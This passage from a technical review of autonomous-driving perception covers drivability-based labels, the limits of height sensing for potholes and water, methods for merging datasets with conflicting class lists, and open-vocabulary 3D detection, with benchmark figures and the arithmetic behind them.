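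Classes defined by use also don't carry over well from one vehicle to another. *MESSI* (2025) labels drone images with surface classes chosen for finding safe landing spots. Grass, soil and gravel are all "soft terrain", and "rough terrain" includes rocks, junk and bleachers. A car's planner would need gravel and grass as separate classes. *WildScenes* (2023), which covers natural environments, mostly labels materials, with classes such as dirt, gravel, mud and water. Asphalt is so rare in that dataset that it is grouped with wooden bridges in a catch-all class.

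Classes defined by material are the better choice for a dataset that many people will reuse, because the label "mud" is correct for every vehicle and each planner can set its own rule for it. The one clear advantage of classes defined by use is that a system can learn how to treat an object without having a name for it.

### Ranking surfaces by drivability

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VOLA*, use that advantage by replacing class names with two scales for every pixel. They considered converting the Cityscapes labels and decided against it, partly because the road class covers 32.6% of all pixels and doesn't separate the car's own lane from a bicycle lane or an oncoming one. Instead they trained on 3,752 frames from the driving simulator CARLA, using these ranks:

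| Rank | Drivability | Vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | the car's own lane ahead | |
| 5 | a lane it may legally change to | |
| 4 | same direction, but not legally reachable | people, cyclists, animals |
| 3 | road blocked by a red light | cars, trucks, buses |
| 2 | off-road area for emergencies | walls, buildings |
| 1 | oncoming lane | light obstacles, roadside structures |
| 0 | nowhere to drive | nothing to collide with |

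The VOLA model runs an image through Qwen3.5, a general model for images and text, and extracts Qwen3.5's internal representation of each 32-by-32-pixel block. A smaller network then turns these representations into a full-resolution map.

On real photographs of unfamiliar objects, such as cows and lost cargo, VOLA gave the correct vulnerability rank to 69.4% of the objects' pixels, averaged over the ranks. The best conventional network trained on the same ranks reached 57.1%, and the best model that received the rank descriptions only as prompts reached 53.9%. Light obstacles were the hardest, at 38.3%. VOLA and the conventional networks all marked at least 97.8% of the objects' pixels as undrivable, but the test scores only those pixels, so a network that marked the entire image as undrivable would get 100%.

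These photographs show objects standing on the ground. Under the team's rules, a pothole or deep water in the car's own lane would get a drivability of 6 and a vulnerability of 0, the most favorable rank on each scale, because the ranks come from the simulator's lane map and object labels. Zhang and colleagues note that others can define more scales, so a team could add one for surface condition, but it would need training images with labeled damage.

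### Measuring height instead of naming surfaces

A height map records how far each patch of ground lies above or below the surrounding road. The planner can use the car's clearance and speed to calculate what is too high or too deep, which annotators can only guess. The map has to be fine-grained. The cubes in Occ3D, for example, are 40 centimeters tall, eight times the depth of a 5-centimeter pothole.

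Holes are hard to measure from far away because the near edge hides the bottom. If a sensor is h meters above the road and the near edge is Z meters away, the line of sight drops by h/Z for every meter it travels. Across a hole of length L, it reaches a depth of

d = L × h / Z

and the sensor can't see anything deeper. The height measurement has an error of its own. With two cameras a distance B apart, each with focal length f in pixels, the error is about

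h × Z × δ / (f × B)

where δ is the error, in pixels, in matching a point between the two images. The table assumes the same camera height and focal length as before, with B at 20 centimeters and δ at a quarter of a pixel.

| Distance | Visible depth, 50 cm pothole | Visible depth, 60 cm manhole | Height error | Time to reach it at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 m | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 3.1 cm | 2.5 s |
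| 20 m | 3.5 cm | 4.2 cm | 1.8 cm | 1.4 s |
| 14 m | 5.0 cm | 6.0 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.0 s |
| 7 m | 10.0 cm | 12.0 cm | 0.6 cm | 0.5 s |

At 35 meters, the cameras can see about 2 centimeters into either a shallow pothole or an open shaft, which is less than the measurement error, so height alone can't distinguish them. Averaging over several frames reduces the error but doesn't show any more of the hole. A network trained on images of open manholes might still recognize one by its appearance. At 14 meters, the cameras could show that the pothole is at least 5 centimeters deep, but a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 meters to stop under hard braking, even with no reaction time.

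Lidar has the same blind spot and captures less of the road surface. According to *AutoExpert*, the lidars on the Argoverse 2 cars have beams at least 0.33 degrees apart. If a lidar is 1.8 meters above the road, neighboring beams hit the surface about 3.2 meters apart at a distance of 30 meters, so a single scan can easily miss a pothole. Later scans fill some of the gaps as the car moves.

A height map also doesn't show how deep water is, because the surface is flat whether the water is 2 centimeters deep or 60. A car with a detailed map of the dry road could estimate the depth by subtracting the road's mapped height from the water level at the puddle's edge. This fails where the flood has washed the road away, or where the map is missing or out of date. Behley and colleagues point out that such maps are mainly made in advance by surveying vehicles, while cars should also be able to drive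 in unmapped areas and adapt to changes.

A height limit low enough to make a car stop for a live cable 2 centimeters thick would also make it stop for every steel plate of that thickness. At 35 meters, the cable would be only about one pixel high in the camera image. Mud and ice can be as flat as dry asphalt, so the planner needs the material as well as the height to choose a safe speed.

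## What merging datasets with conflicting class lists has shown

Mapillary Vistas labels potholes separately and Cityscapes labels them as road, so a team training one network on both has to decide what a Cityscapes road label means. Merging datasets exposes such gaps, because an object that one list covers and another omits gets conflicting labels in the training data. Researchers can measure the harm by comparing the merged model with models trained on each dataset alone.

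### How class lists conflict

The table's examples of finer classes and partial overlap come from Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation*. The bicycle example comes from Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Annotation Gaps*.

| Conflict | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Finer and coarser classes | Cityscapes has one class for road, and Vistas divides the same area into eight, including pothole, manhole and bike lane |
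| Partial overlap | A pickup is a truck in VIPER (images from a video game), a car in Vistas and a van in ADE20K (everyday photographs) |
| Missing class | Argoverse 2 has boxes for dogs, and Waymo Open has none |
| Different box rules | Cityscapes separates a cyclist from the bicycle, and Waymo Open draws one box around both |

A detector trained on merged datasets can do worse than one trained on less data if one of the datasets leaves a class unlabeled. Suppose one dataset has 1,000 boxes around dogs, and another shows 3,000 dogs without boxes, which training treats as background. As in the earlier calculation for children and adults, a network that can't tell the datasets apart learns to give dogs a score of 1,000 / 4,000, or 0.25, so it would never report a dog at a confidence threshold of 0.35.

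Rules for drawing boxes matter even where the class names agree. Waymo's manual leaves a pushed shopping cart out of the pedestrian's box. If another team's manual included it, and the person took up 0.7 by 0.7 meters seen from above with the cart adding a meter in front, the two boxes would overlap by 41% (intersection over union) and their centers would be half a meter apart. A benchmark that requires 50% overlap would count the larger box as a false detection and the pedestrian as missed.

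Kennerley and colleagues write that nuImages, a camera dataset from the nuScenes team, has one box around a bicycle and its rider. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *UniFlow* that the bicycle boxes in nuScenes exclude the rider. The two datasets may follow different rules, or one description may be mistaken, so anyone merging them should check the actual labels.

### One list and manual relabeling

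Lambert, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *MSeg*, merged seven datasets with pixel labels, four of them recorded on roads. Together they had 316 classes, even after the team had combined synonyms. The team compared each class with the other datasets and applied these rules:

- If another dataset has a class with the same meaning, combine the two.
- If no other dataset contains such objects, keep the class. The auto-rickshaws in a dataset from India are an example.
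- If the class is part of a broader class elsewhere, ask people to sort the broader class's existing masks into finer classes.
- If sorting would require new outlines, merge the finer class into the broader one.
- If two classes overlap and neither contains the other, mark the masks as unlabeled.

Merging the datasets produced a list of 194 classes. Crowd workers sorted 221,323 masks from 31 classes, which took 1.34 years of combined working time. Five people judged each batch, and the majority decided.

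The fourth rule removed the pothole class. Cityscapes had not labeled potholes separately from road, so the team merged the Vistas classes for potholes, bike lanes and crosswalks into road. The merged list was therefore less informative about road damage than the Vistas list.

The team tested the result on driving datasets that it had kept out of training. Scores are mean IoU.

| Training data | CamVid (UK) | WildDash (worldwide, difficult scenes) | KITTI (Germany) |
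| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes only | 76.1% | 30.1% | 57.6% |
| Vistas only | 82.1% | 55.4% | 67.7% |
| All seven, classes merged by name | 56.3% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| All seven, MSeg list without relabeling | 82.0% | 62.7% | 65.5% |
| All seven, MSeg list with relabeling | 83.3% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

Training on datasets merged by class name did worse than training on Vistas alone on two of the three test sets. This is partly because the scoring credited an answer only if the training class and the test class had the same name. Relabeling 221,323 masks changed these scores by less than two points in either direction. The clear gain over Vistas alone is on the WildDash test, which has only 70 images.

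On the original datasets, the merged model raised the score on Cityscapes from 77.5% to 80.4% and lowered it on COCO from 52.7% to 50.7%. These figures cover only the classes that survived the merge. A 2020 competition scored models on all 65 Vistas classes, and MSeg reached 34.2% against the winner's 40.4%. The ranking reversed when the 19 Vistas classes that MSeg had merged away were excluded, with MSeg leading 48.3% to 43.5%. MSeg's lower score matches what it would get by scoring zero on those 19 classes, because 48.3 × 46/65 is 34.2.

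### A loss that accepts coarse labels

Bevandić and colleagues avoid relabeling by treating a coarse label as a set of possible fine classes. They divide overlapping classes until none overlap. In the pickup example, this gives the classes car, van, pickup and truck. The VIPER label "truck" then means "truck or pickup", and the Vistas label "car" means "car, van or pickup".

The network outputs a probability p for each fine class u. The loss for a pixel with label y adds up the probabilities of all the fine classes that y allows:

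L = −ln Σ pᵤ, summed over every fine class u in the set for y

Suppose Cityscapes labels a pixel as road, and a network with three fine classes gives it 0.5 for plain road, 0.2 for pothole and 0.3 for car. As before, training raises a score when its gradient is negative.

| How training reads the label | Loss | Gradient on plain road / pothole / car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Plain road" | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 | −0.50 / +0.20 / +0.30 |
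| "Plain road or pothole" | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 | −0.21 / −0.09 / +0.30 |

With the first reading, training lowers the pothole score at every Cityscapes pothole. With the second, it raises both road scores and lowers only the car score. The larger road score rises more, so the network could never learn to find potholes from Cityscapes labels alone and has to learn this from Vistas.

The method can't learn a fine class if every label that includes it also includes the same other fine class, because the network can always predict the other one instead. Bevandić and colleagues remove such classes before training. If every dataset labels potholes as road, merging them therefore won't produce a pothole detector, no matter how many are merged.

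On the seven MSeg datasets, their list has 255 classes. A network trained with this loss on the original labels reached 44.2% on all 65 Vistas classes, against 28.7% for the same network trained on MSeg's relabeled data. On Cityscapes, where MSeg had kept every class, it scored slightly lower, at 76.1% against 77.0%. Training with the loss therefore preserved distinctions that MSeg had dropped, with slightly lower accuracy on common classes. The mean over 65 classes doesn't show how well the network detected potholes.

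Building such a list still takes judgment. In *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (2021), the same group counted 294 classes in the same seven datasets. *Automatic universal taxonomies for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) describes a way to find relations between classes automatically and reports scores comparable to those of the manual list.

### Separating the list from the camera and the city

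Two datasets usually differ in cameras, streets and weather as well as in classes, so a low score after merging could have several causes. Bevandić and colleagues ran a cleaner test by splitting the Cityscapes training images in half and changing the labels. They grouped cars with buses and trucks as "four-wheel vehicle" in one half and with bicycles and motorcycles as "personal vehicle" in the other, so neither half had a separate label for cars.

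| Training method | IoU for cars | Mean IoU, 19 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels, for comparison | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Summed-probability loss | 93.6% | 74.3% |
| Merge only identical classes | 92.4% | 71.4% |
| Keep every class of both halves separate | 91.1% | 67.6% |
| Ignore the grouped labels | 0% | 58.7% |

The network learned to recognize cars from the overlap of two labels, neither of which meant "car". The halves cover different cities, but the camera is the same and the streets are similar, so the conflict between the lists explains most of the differences in the table. Keeping the classes separate lowered the score by 8.6 points, and the summed-probability loss recovered all but 1.9 of them. Cars are the easiest case, since they are common and look alike. The test doesn't show that a network could learn a class as rare as wheelchairs from overlapping labels.

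Conflicting class lists seem to hurt performance much less when the datasets are easy to tell apart. After training on Cityscapes and Vistas together, a network with separate classes for each dataset scored 76.8% on Cityscapes, 0.2 points below one trained with the summed-probability loss. Bevandić and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes Cityscapes images by their uniform camera and surroundings, and then predicts Cityscapes classes.

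A network can therefore score well on both original datasets without resolving the conflict between their class lists. In a car with a different camera, the same network might label a pothole as Vistas "pothole" or Cityscapes "road", depending on which dataset the image resembles. On five driving datasets left out of training, the network with separate classes scored 0.4 to 1.6 points lower than the other network, so the average difference was modest.

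### Learning the list from a detector's scores

Zhou, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Simple Multi-dataset Detection*, let the merged list follow from how a box detector behaves:

1. Train one network on all datasets, with a separate output layer for each dataset's classes.
2. Run it on validation images and compare the scores that different output layers give to the same objects.
3. For each plausible group of classes, average their scores and calculate how much average precision (AP) the averaging costs.
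4. Choose the groups with the lowest total cost, plus a fixed penalty λ for each class on the final list.
5. Retrain the network on that list.

Each original class belongs to exactly one group. Merging two classes removes one penalty of λ, so it lowers the total loss when it raises the rest of the loss by less than λ.

The procedure reduced the 945 classes in three large photograph collections to 701, while an expert's list had 659. The learned list correctly combined "cow" with "cattle". It also kept three classes called "oven" separate, because one dataset's boxes include the cooktop, another's include the control panel and the third's cover only the front door. A person merging by name would have missed this difference. The learned list was only slightly more accurate than the expert's, with an average mAP of 41.9% against 41.6%.

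The procedure does not represent one class as containing another, so it treats "person" and "boy" as unrelated. In driving data, it could treat "pedestrian" and "child" as competing labels for the same object.

For a test on unseen driving datasets, the team added Vistas to the training data. Boxes had to overlap by 50%.

| Detector | Cityscapes | KITTI | WildDash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best detector trained on one of the four datasets | 44.7% | 37.8% | 27.6% |
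| All four datasets, separate outputs | 48.4% | 38.9% | 34.4% |
| All four datasets, learned list | 52.6% | 39.9% | 34.7% |

The last two rows use the same training datasets, so the learned list accounts for roughly 4 points on Cityscapes and 1 point or less on the others. The rest of the gain comes from more varied images.

Zhou and colleagues also found that part of the apparent drop in performance from merging comes from training too briefly. After a short training run, the shared network scored 3.2 points lower than a detector trained only on Objects365, one of the photograph collections. After four times as much training, the gap was 0.3 points.

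### Filling in the classes that a dataset omits

For each image, Zhou and colleagues apply the loss only to the classes that the source dataset annotates, so an unlabeled dog in a Waymo image has no effect on the dog score. This prevents the damage in the earlier example, but the detector still learns nothing from the 3,000 unlabeled dogs.

Zhao, Schulter and colleagues (2020), in *Object Detection with a Unified Label Space from Multiple Datasets*, tried to use objects that a dataset leaves unlabeled. They began with a version of the summed-probability loss. If a dataset labels only vehicles and pedestrians, a candidate box that matches no label must be either background or one of the omitted classes. Suppose the detector gives the box a probability of 0.50 for dog, 0.30 for background and 0.20 for the two labeled classes together. The loss is −ln(0.50 + 0.30) = 0.22, compared with −ln 0.30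 = 1.20 if the box were trained as background. But this loss doesn't indicate which of the allowed answers is correct, and it never treats any box as definite background.

Their solution is to let other detectors supply the missing labels, called pseudo-labels:

1. Train a separate detector on each dataset.
2. Run each detector on the other datasets' images, and keep its boxes for classes that those datasets omit.
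3. While training the combined detector, compare each unmatched candidate with these boxes. If it overlaps one that has a high enough score, train it toward that class, with a weight that depends on the score.
4. Treat all other unmatched candidates as background.

In the last step, every dog that the dog detector missed counts as background again. Pseudo-labels therefore help most with classes that a detector already finds reliably, which excludes rare hazards.

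Kennerley and colleagues add a correction stage. A second network looks at the human labels alongside the pseudo-labels and rewrites both in the class list and box style of one target dataset. It can, for example, turn Waymo's single cyclist box into a rider box and a bicycle box for Cityscapes. They tested this with 3,000 images from each dataset:

| Target dataset | Trained on the target alone | With pseudo-labels | With corrected labels |
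| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | 55.2% | 56.9% | 59.6% |
| nuImages | 39.2% | 40.6% | 41.5% |
| Waymo Open | 44.6% | 45.6% | 47.9% |

In another test, the method raised AP from 45.0% to 53.4% on a dataset of 1,571 images but lowered it from 57.2% to 56.1% on one of 69,852 images. Doubling the training time raised AP on the larger dataset to 57.6%. The team does not report a baseline trained for twice as long, so it is unclear whether merging improves AP on a dataset that size.

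Merging datasets this way leaves the target class list unchanged. A team that merges nuImages into Waymo Open gets better boxes for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists but still has no class for shopping carts.

### Merging lidar datasets

Lidar datasets also differ in their sensors: the nuScenes lidar has 32 beams and Waymo's has 64, so the same pedestrian returns fewer points in nuScenes. Typical object sizes vary by country too. If a detector trained on cars of 3.9 by 1.6 meters predicts a box of that size for a car of 4.8 by 2.1 meters, the box overlaps the true one by at most 62%, and a benchmark that requires 70% overlap would count the car as missed.

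According to *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025), 3D detectors trained on several datasets do worse than detectors trained on each dataset alone. *LargeAD* (2025) lists earlier attempts to overcome this, including MDT3D and MS3D++ for detection, and notes that they also had to handle conflicting class lists.

Li and colleagues tested whether the classes are the main obstacle to merging datasets. They trained networks to estimate how each lidar point moves between two scans, a task that requires no classes. Merging Argoverse 2, Waymo Open and nuScenes without changing the networks' design reduced error by 35% on nuScenes and 5% on Waymo Open compared with the best previous results. They then added a second output that sorts points into four broad classes: car, pedestrian, other vulnerable road users, and other. The table shows the mean IoU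 of that output.

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the three merged datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argoverse 2 | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| nuScenes | 70.5% | 79.9% |
| Waymo Open | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| TruckScenes (not among the three) | 64.6% | 40.5% |

The merged model's mean drops on Waymo Open because it includes a score of zero for the "other" class, which has no Waymo labels. The Waymo-only model's mean leaves that class out. On the remaining three classes, the merged model's mean is 85.3%, 6 points higher than the Waymo-only model's.

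The drop on TruckScenes is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to dataset-specific biases. But TruckScenes was recorded from a truck on highways with different lidars, and the comparison model was trained on it. The paper gives no class scores on TruckScenes for models trained only on Argoverse 2, Waymo Open or nuScenes. Those scores would show whether merging helped or hurt. The merged model did better than the TruckScenes-trained model on the main measure of motion error, so the change of sensor and road did not hurt all measures equally.

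Other lidar researchers remove the conflicts by shortening the list. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) compares models across KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open on ten classes that all three share. This leaves out anything that only one dataset labels, such as debris in nuScenes. *3DLabelProp* (2025) instead uses nine lists for different combinations of training and test data, because a single list can hide the distinction between classes such as bicyclist and motorcyclist. This keeps more detail but makes the scores harder to compare.

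A third dataset, ParisLuco3D, has labels for every class in both SemanticKITTI and nuScenes. Researchers can use it to score models trained on either list on the same streets, without merging classes. The models still differ in the sensors and cities they trained on, so researchers can't attribute a difference in scores to the list alone.

### A default mapping in current software

The py123d library converts driving datasets into a common format. Each dataset keeps its own labels, and the function to_default() translates them into a shared list. On the py123d page for Waymo's perception data, codes 1 to 4 mean vehicle, pedestrian, sign and cyclist. On the page for Waymo's motion data, code 3 means cyclist and code 4 means "other". Software that merged the two datasets by number would mislabel every traffic sign as a cyclist, which is one reason to translate through a shared list of names.

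A function that returns one label for each original class can merge classes but can't split them, whatever classes the shared list contains. Kennerley and colleagues count five Cityscapes classes and nine nuImages classes within Waymo's "vehicle". The function has to give every Waymo vehicle the same label and can't return "car, truck or bus", the form the summed-probability loss needs. Translating names also leaves the boxes unchanged, and it can't distinguish an image with no dogs from one where nobody labeled dogs.

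Converting a dataset to a higher frame rate can also leave objects unlabeled. py123d can raise nuScenes from two labeled frames a second to ten by estimating the boxes in between. It leaves out objects that have a label in only one of the two neighboring labeled frames, and records zero lidar points for every estimated box. Applying MMDetection3D's filter for boxes without lidar or radar points to the converted data would delete all the boxes in about four out of five frames, and training could then treat every car and pedestrian in those frames as background.

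## Open-vocabulary detection as a replacement for the list

Merging datasets can make a class list longer, but the list is still fixed when training starts. An open-vocabulary detector takes its class names as text while it runs, so an engineer could add "shopping cart" by typing the words.

Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, point out that a detector trained on ten classes has no way to report an eleventh. Adding a class takes new labels and retraining. General-purpose image models have already learned from web pictures of strollers, horses and fallen trees. Yang and colleagues showed how much such a model can help with rare nuScenes classes.

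An open list may also help in training, where a closed detector often learns to treat unlisted objects as background. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo detector that learns to recognize objects from clusters of lidar points, whether or not anyone labeled them. Restricting this step to places where people had drawn boxes lowered mAP on Waymo's three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists) from 44.8% to 32.3%. Training on unlisted objects therefore helped the detector even with the listed classes.

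### Matching objects to words

Many of these systems build on models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the caption fits the image. An open-vocabulary detector computes such a list f for each region and compares it with the list tₖ for each prompt k:

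sₖ = (f · tₖ) / (‖f‖ × ‖tₖ‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The region gets the name with the highest similarity. Some systems convert the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, often after multiplying them by about 100. The table shows an invented example for a region that contains a shopping cart.

| Prompts | Similarities | Chosen name | Probability |
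| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| car, pedestrian | 0.18, 0.21 | pedestrian | 95% |
| car, pedestrian, shopping cart | 0.18, 0.21, 0.27 | shopping cart | 99.7% |

Adding the extra phrase corrects the name without retraining. When the phrase is missing, the detector reports a pedestrian with high confidence, as a closed-vocabulary detector might. A minimum similarity threshold could filter out such matches, but here it would have to fall between 0.21 and 0.27.

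Whether an open-vocabulary system can find an object that no prompt describes depends on its design. Deniz and Koçyiğit use SAM 3, a model from Meta that takes a phrase and outlines every matching object in an image. If no phrase matches a cart, SAM 3 doesn't outline it. Huang and colleagues' detector draws boxes without classes and names them afterward, so it can box the cart whatever the prompts are, though it may give it the wrong name.

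An open-world detector reports objects that fit no known class as "unknown". People later name and label some of them, then train the detector on the new classes while trying to preserve its ability to detect the old ones. This works only if the detector proposes a box for the object, and box proposal was a major weakness in the earlier tests with withheld classes. Open-ended models instead generate a name for each region.

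### Getting from pixels to 3D boxes

A planner needs positions in meters, but the image models output only pixels. Deniz and Koçyiğit convert one into the other with fixed rules:

1. Run SAM 3 on each camera image with 13 phrases, such as "car", "traffic cone" and "excavator".
2. Project the lidar points into the image and keep those inside each outline.
3. Discard points whose distance differs too much from the median (by more than 1.5 meters for a pedestrian or 6 for a bus), since they probably belong to the background or to something in front.
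4. Place a box around the remaining points, using the typical size of the class.

*OV-Uni3DETR* (2024) also converts image detections into 3D boxes and adds them to the output of a trained 3D detector to fill in objects the detector missed.

Engineers can instead train a lidar network to imitate the image model, which is called distillation. Najibi, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving*, developed an early version at Waymo called UP-VL. Their software copied image features from the camera pixels to the lidar points, grouped the points into objects by position and motion, and followed each object through the recording to estimate its full size. A lidar detector then trained on the resulting boxes, which had no class names. It also learned to predict a feature list yₚ for each lidar point p that resembled the copied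 image features fₚ, with the loss

L = 1 − cos(yₚ, fₚ)

At run time this detector needs no camera. Each point gets the best-matching prompt, and the points in a box vote on its name.

When features are copied point by point, a small misalignment can give a point on a car the features of a pole in front of it. Huang and colleagues therefore average the features over each object's region in the image and leave out objects hidden behind others. They also have Gemini 2.5 Flash write short descriptions of each object, such as "a white sedan stopped in traffic", and train the detector to match the descriptions too.

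Distant objects are harder to detect because they have few lidar points and take up few pixels. *Find n' Propagate* (Etchegaray, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that automatically labels objects of new classes and repeatedly trains on them. A "remote simulator" varies these examples to reduce the bias toward objects near the camera. They report a 53% improvement in recall on new classes and up to 3.97 times the AP.

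### Scores on familiar classes

On Waymo Open, UP-VL reached an mAP of 35.8% over two classes, vehicles and a combined class of pedestrians and cyclists. Huang and colleagues reached 44.5%. Both tests counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least 40%. At that threshold, a correctly sized box for a 4.8-meter car could be 2 meters too far forward and still count. Waymo's own benchmark requires 70% overlap, which allows about 0.85 meters.

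The nuScenes results allow a comparison with closed detectors. The table covers the work above and *OV-SCAN* (2025), whose detector learns from automatically fitted 3D boxes. *OV-SCAN* also reports the scores for UP-VL, Find n' Propagate and OpenSight, which converts an image detector's boxes into 3D.

| Detector | Human labels used to train the 3D detector | mAP, ten classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
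| UP-VL | none | 11.3% |
| Find n' Propagate | none | 16.7% |
| OpenSight | none | 22.9% |
| Deniz and Koçyiğit | none (no 3D detector to train) | 29.8% |
| *OV-SCAN* | none | 31.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | boxes without class names | 36.9% |
| *OV-SCAN*, trained on human boxes | boxes | 49.8% |
| CenterPoint, a closed detector | boxes and class names | 59.6% |

Open-vocabulary scores have risen quickly since 2023, but the best score without human labels is still only about half of CenterPoint's. Some classes score near zero, and AP for trailers is below 1% for every open-vocabulary detector in the table except the version trained on human boxes, which reached 12.4%.

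Deniz and Koçyiğit tested how much of the gap comes from misplaced boxes and how much from wrong names. They kept SAM 3's names and scores but replaced its boxes with CenterPoint's wherever the two could be matched, and mAP rose from 29.8% to 41.3%. When they instead combined CenterPoint's boxes with SAM 3's names, mAP was 37% to 40%, compared with 59.6% with CenterPoint's own names. Open-vocabulary naming therefore lowered mAP by about 20 points, even with good boxes and ten familiar classes.

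Finding the objects was a smaller problem. SAM 3 outlined and correctly named 84.2% of the labeled objects, and outlined another 3.3% under the wrong name. For construction vehicles, those shares were 57.5% and 19.2%.

### Scores on new classes

Researchers often test "novel" classes by withholding some of a benchmark's usual classes from training. In *HQ-OV3D* (2025), the novel classes are trucks, buses, motorcycles and traffic cones, while the detector trains on trailers, bicycles and cars. The paper follows a grouping by shape, so the novel classes resemble known ones. A bus may be new to the part of the detector that draws 3D boxes, but the image model has probably learned from thousands of pictures of buses.

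*Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* (2025) uses only eight Argoverse 2 classes, to match nuScenes, although Argoverse 2 also labels strollers, wheelchairs and dogs. *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) criticizes the usual scoring more generally, for measuring how well a detector fits a user-supplied vocabulary rather than whether it can discover anything outside it.

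*OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds labels for 6,597 unusual objects, such as open manhole covers, cement blocks and tangled wires, to 2,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, KITTI, nuScenes, ONCE and Waymo Open. With the datasets' own labels, the benchmark covers 206 categories. A detection counts only if it is close enough to the object and the CLIP similarity between its name and the label is high enough. All the detectors below were trained on nuScenes. Recall is averaged over several distance limits.

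| Detector | AP, all objects | Recall, nuScenes classes | Recall, other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFusion (closed) | 15.6% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| Find n' Propagate (open-vocabulary) | 8.9% | 18.5% | 10.8% |
| Xia and colleagues (open-ended) | 15.1% | 14.5% | 11.2% |
| The open-ended detector combined with BEVFusion | 16.3% | 64.8% | 10.6% |

The recall columns cover only scenes from nuScenes. The open detectors found and named about one in ten objects from classes outside nuScenes training, but recognized far fewer of the familiar objects than BEVFusion did. Combining the two kinds of detector kept most of the advantages of both.

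BEVFusion's score of zero is weak evidence about safety. A closed detector that boxes a cement block and calls it a barrier gets no credit, although a car could still avoid the block. The benchmark may also leave out some of the hardest objects, because an AI model proposed the scenes before people checked them, and it could have missed objects it didn't recognize as unusual.

### Why prompts are still a class list

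Someone still has to choose the prompts for an open-vocabulary model, and what the model matches to a word can differ from what the annotation manual includes. When Deniz and Koçyiğit prompted SAM 3 with "person", it outlined people on advertising billboards, which Waymo's manual tells annotators to leave out. Changing the prompt to "pedestrian" fixed this error, but an engineer would have to notice such errors before correcting them.

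The trailer results show a mismatch that is harder to fix. SAM 3 outlined 79.5% of the trailers in nuScenes under the right name, but it often also produced a higher-scoring outline labeled "truck". Cityscapes counts a trailer behind a truck as part of the truck, so the same output could be right under one labeling manual and wrong under another. UP-VL also matched the query "truck" to a crane.

Najibi and colleagues used 17 words to recognize just two classes. The words for vehicles included "minivan", "school bus" and "fire truck", and removing words from the set lowered the score. Xia and colleagues prompted the image detectors that need text input with the common class names from all five datasets, plus "object that affects traffic" and "others", which serve as a catch-all class in text form.

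Other choices are less visible because they affect which objects get boxes. Najibi and colleagues chose 11 background words, including "tree", "vegetation" and "wall", and discarded any group of points that matched them almost entirely. This filter would probably have removed a fallen tree in the lane from the training boxes. Huang and colleagues trained their Waymo detector's box output on the same automatic labels, so the detector could learn what a fallen tree looks like and still fail to draw a box around one.

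Grouping points into objects also replaces a rule in the manual. UP-VL groups points that are less than a meter apart and move alike, so a person and the shopping cart they push would probably get one box. The system of Deniz and Koçyiğit needs a typical size, a distance tolerance and a minimum number of pixels for each class, so adding "stroller" means setting those three values as well as supplying the word.

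A team could instead put the whole manual into the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 69.0% with Waymo's full pedestrian rules and 71.4% with a condensed version. Starting from the full rules, Vats and colleagues raised the score to 73.9% by selecting the rules relevant to each image and splitting the image into two crops, then to 80.6% by adding repeated checking.

The remaining errors included misapplied rules. In one image, the method left out a handheld umbrella because it wrongly judged it to be longer than two meters. In another, it had labeled two cyclists as pedestrians and corrected only one. The test used a 2025 model, so newer models may follow the rules better. But the near-zero debris scores in *AutoExpert* suggest that instructions can't settle every case.

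Open-ended detectors need no prompts, but they only move the choice of hazards to the planner. Somebody still has to decide whether the car should stop for outputs such as "concrete lump", "rubble" or "grey bag".

### False alarms, distance and delay

Open detectors also report many things that aren't hazards. Xia and colleagues found that these detectors tended to draw boxes around things unrelated to driving, such as the sky, or several boxes around parts of one object. With a low threshold, Deniz and Koçyiğit's system produced about 46 boxes per frame, compared with 20 labeled objects. Some of the extra boxes may enclose real objects that the benchmark doesn't score, such as police cars. AP hardly penalizes extra boxes with low scores, but a car has to respond to them or filter them out.

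False boxes also harm tracking. *NOVA* (2026) presents a tracker for new classes that raised the main tracking score on them to 22.4%, from 2.2% for an earlier open-vocabulary tracker. In another test, with boxes from Find n' Propagate, the score on new classes was below −100%. This measure falls below zero when errors outnumber real objects, and the paper attributes the result to noisy boxes that better tracking can't repair.

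Position errors matter most for distant objects. Deniz and Koçyiğit's system placed a box within 4 meters of 94% of objects less than 15 meters away, but only 55% of those beyond 30 meters. The *OV-SCAN* detector scored an mAP of 48.1% on objects within 18 meters and 27.7% on all objects within 54 meters. Closed detectors also get worse with distance, so these figures don't show how much of the decline comes from the open vocabulary.

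Large image models are also slow. Deniz and Koçyiğit processed 6,019 frames in about an hour on one data-center graphics processor, or 0.6 seconds per frame, using 13 phrases and six images per frame. Each added phrase increases that time. The method of Vats and colleagues makes three calls to Gemini per round, at about 1.1 seconds each, and averages 2.66 rounds. That is nearly nine seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 120 meters.

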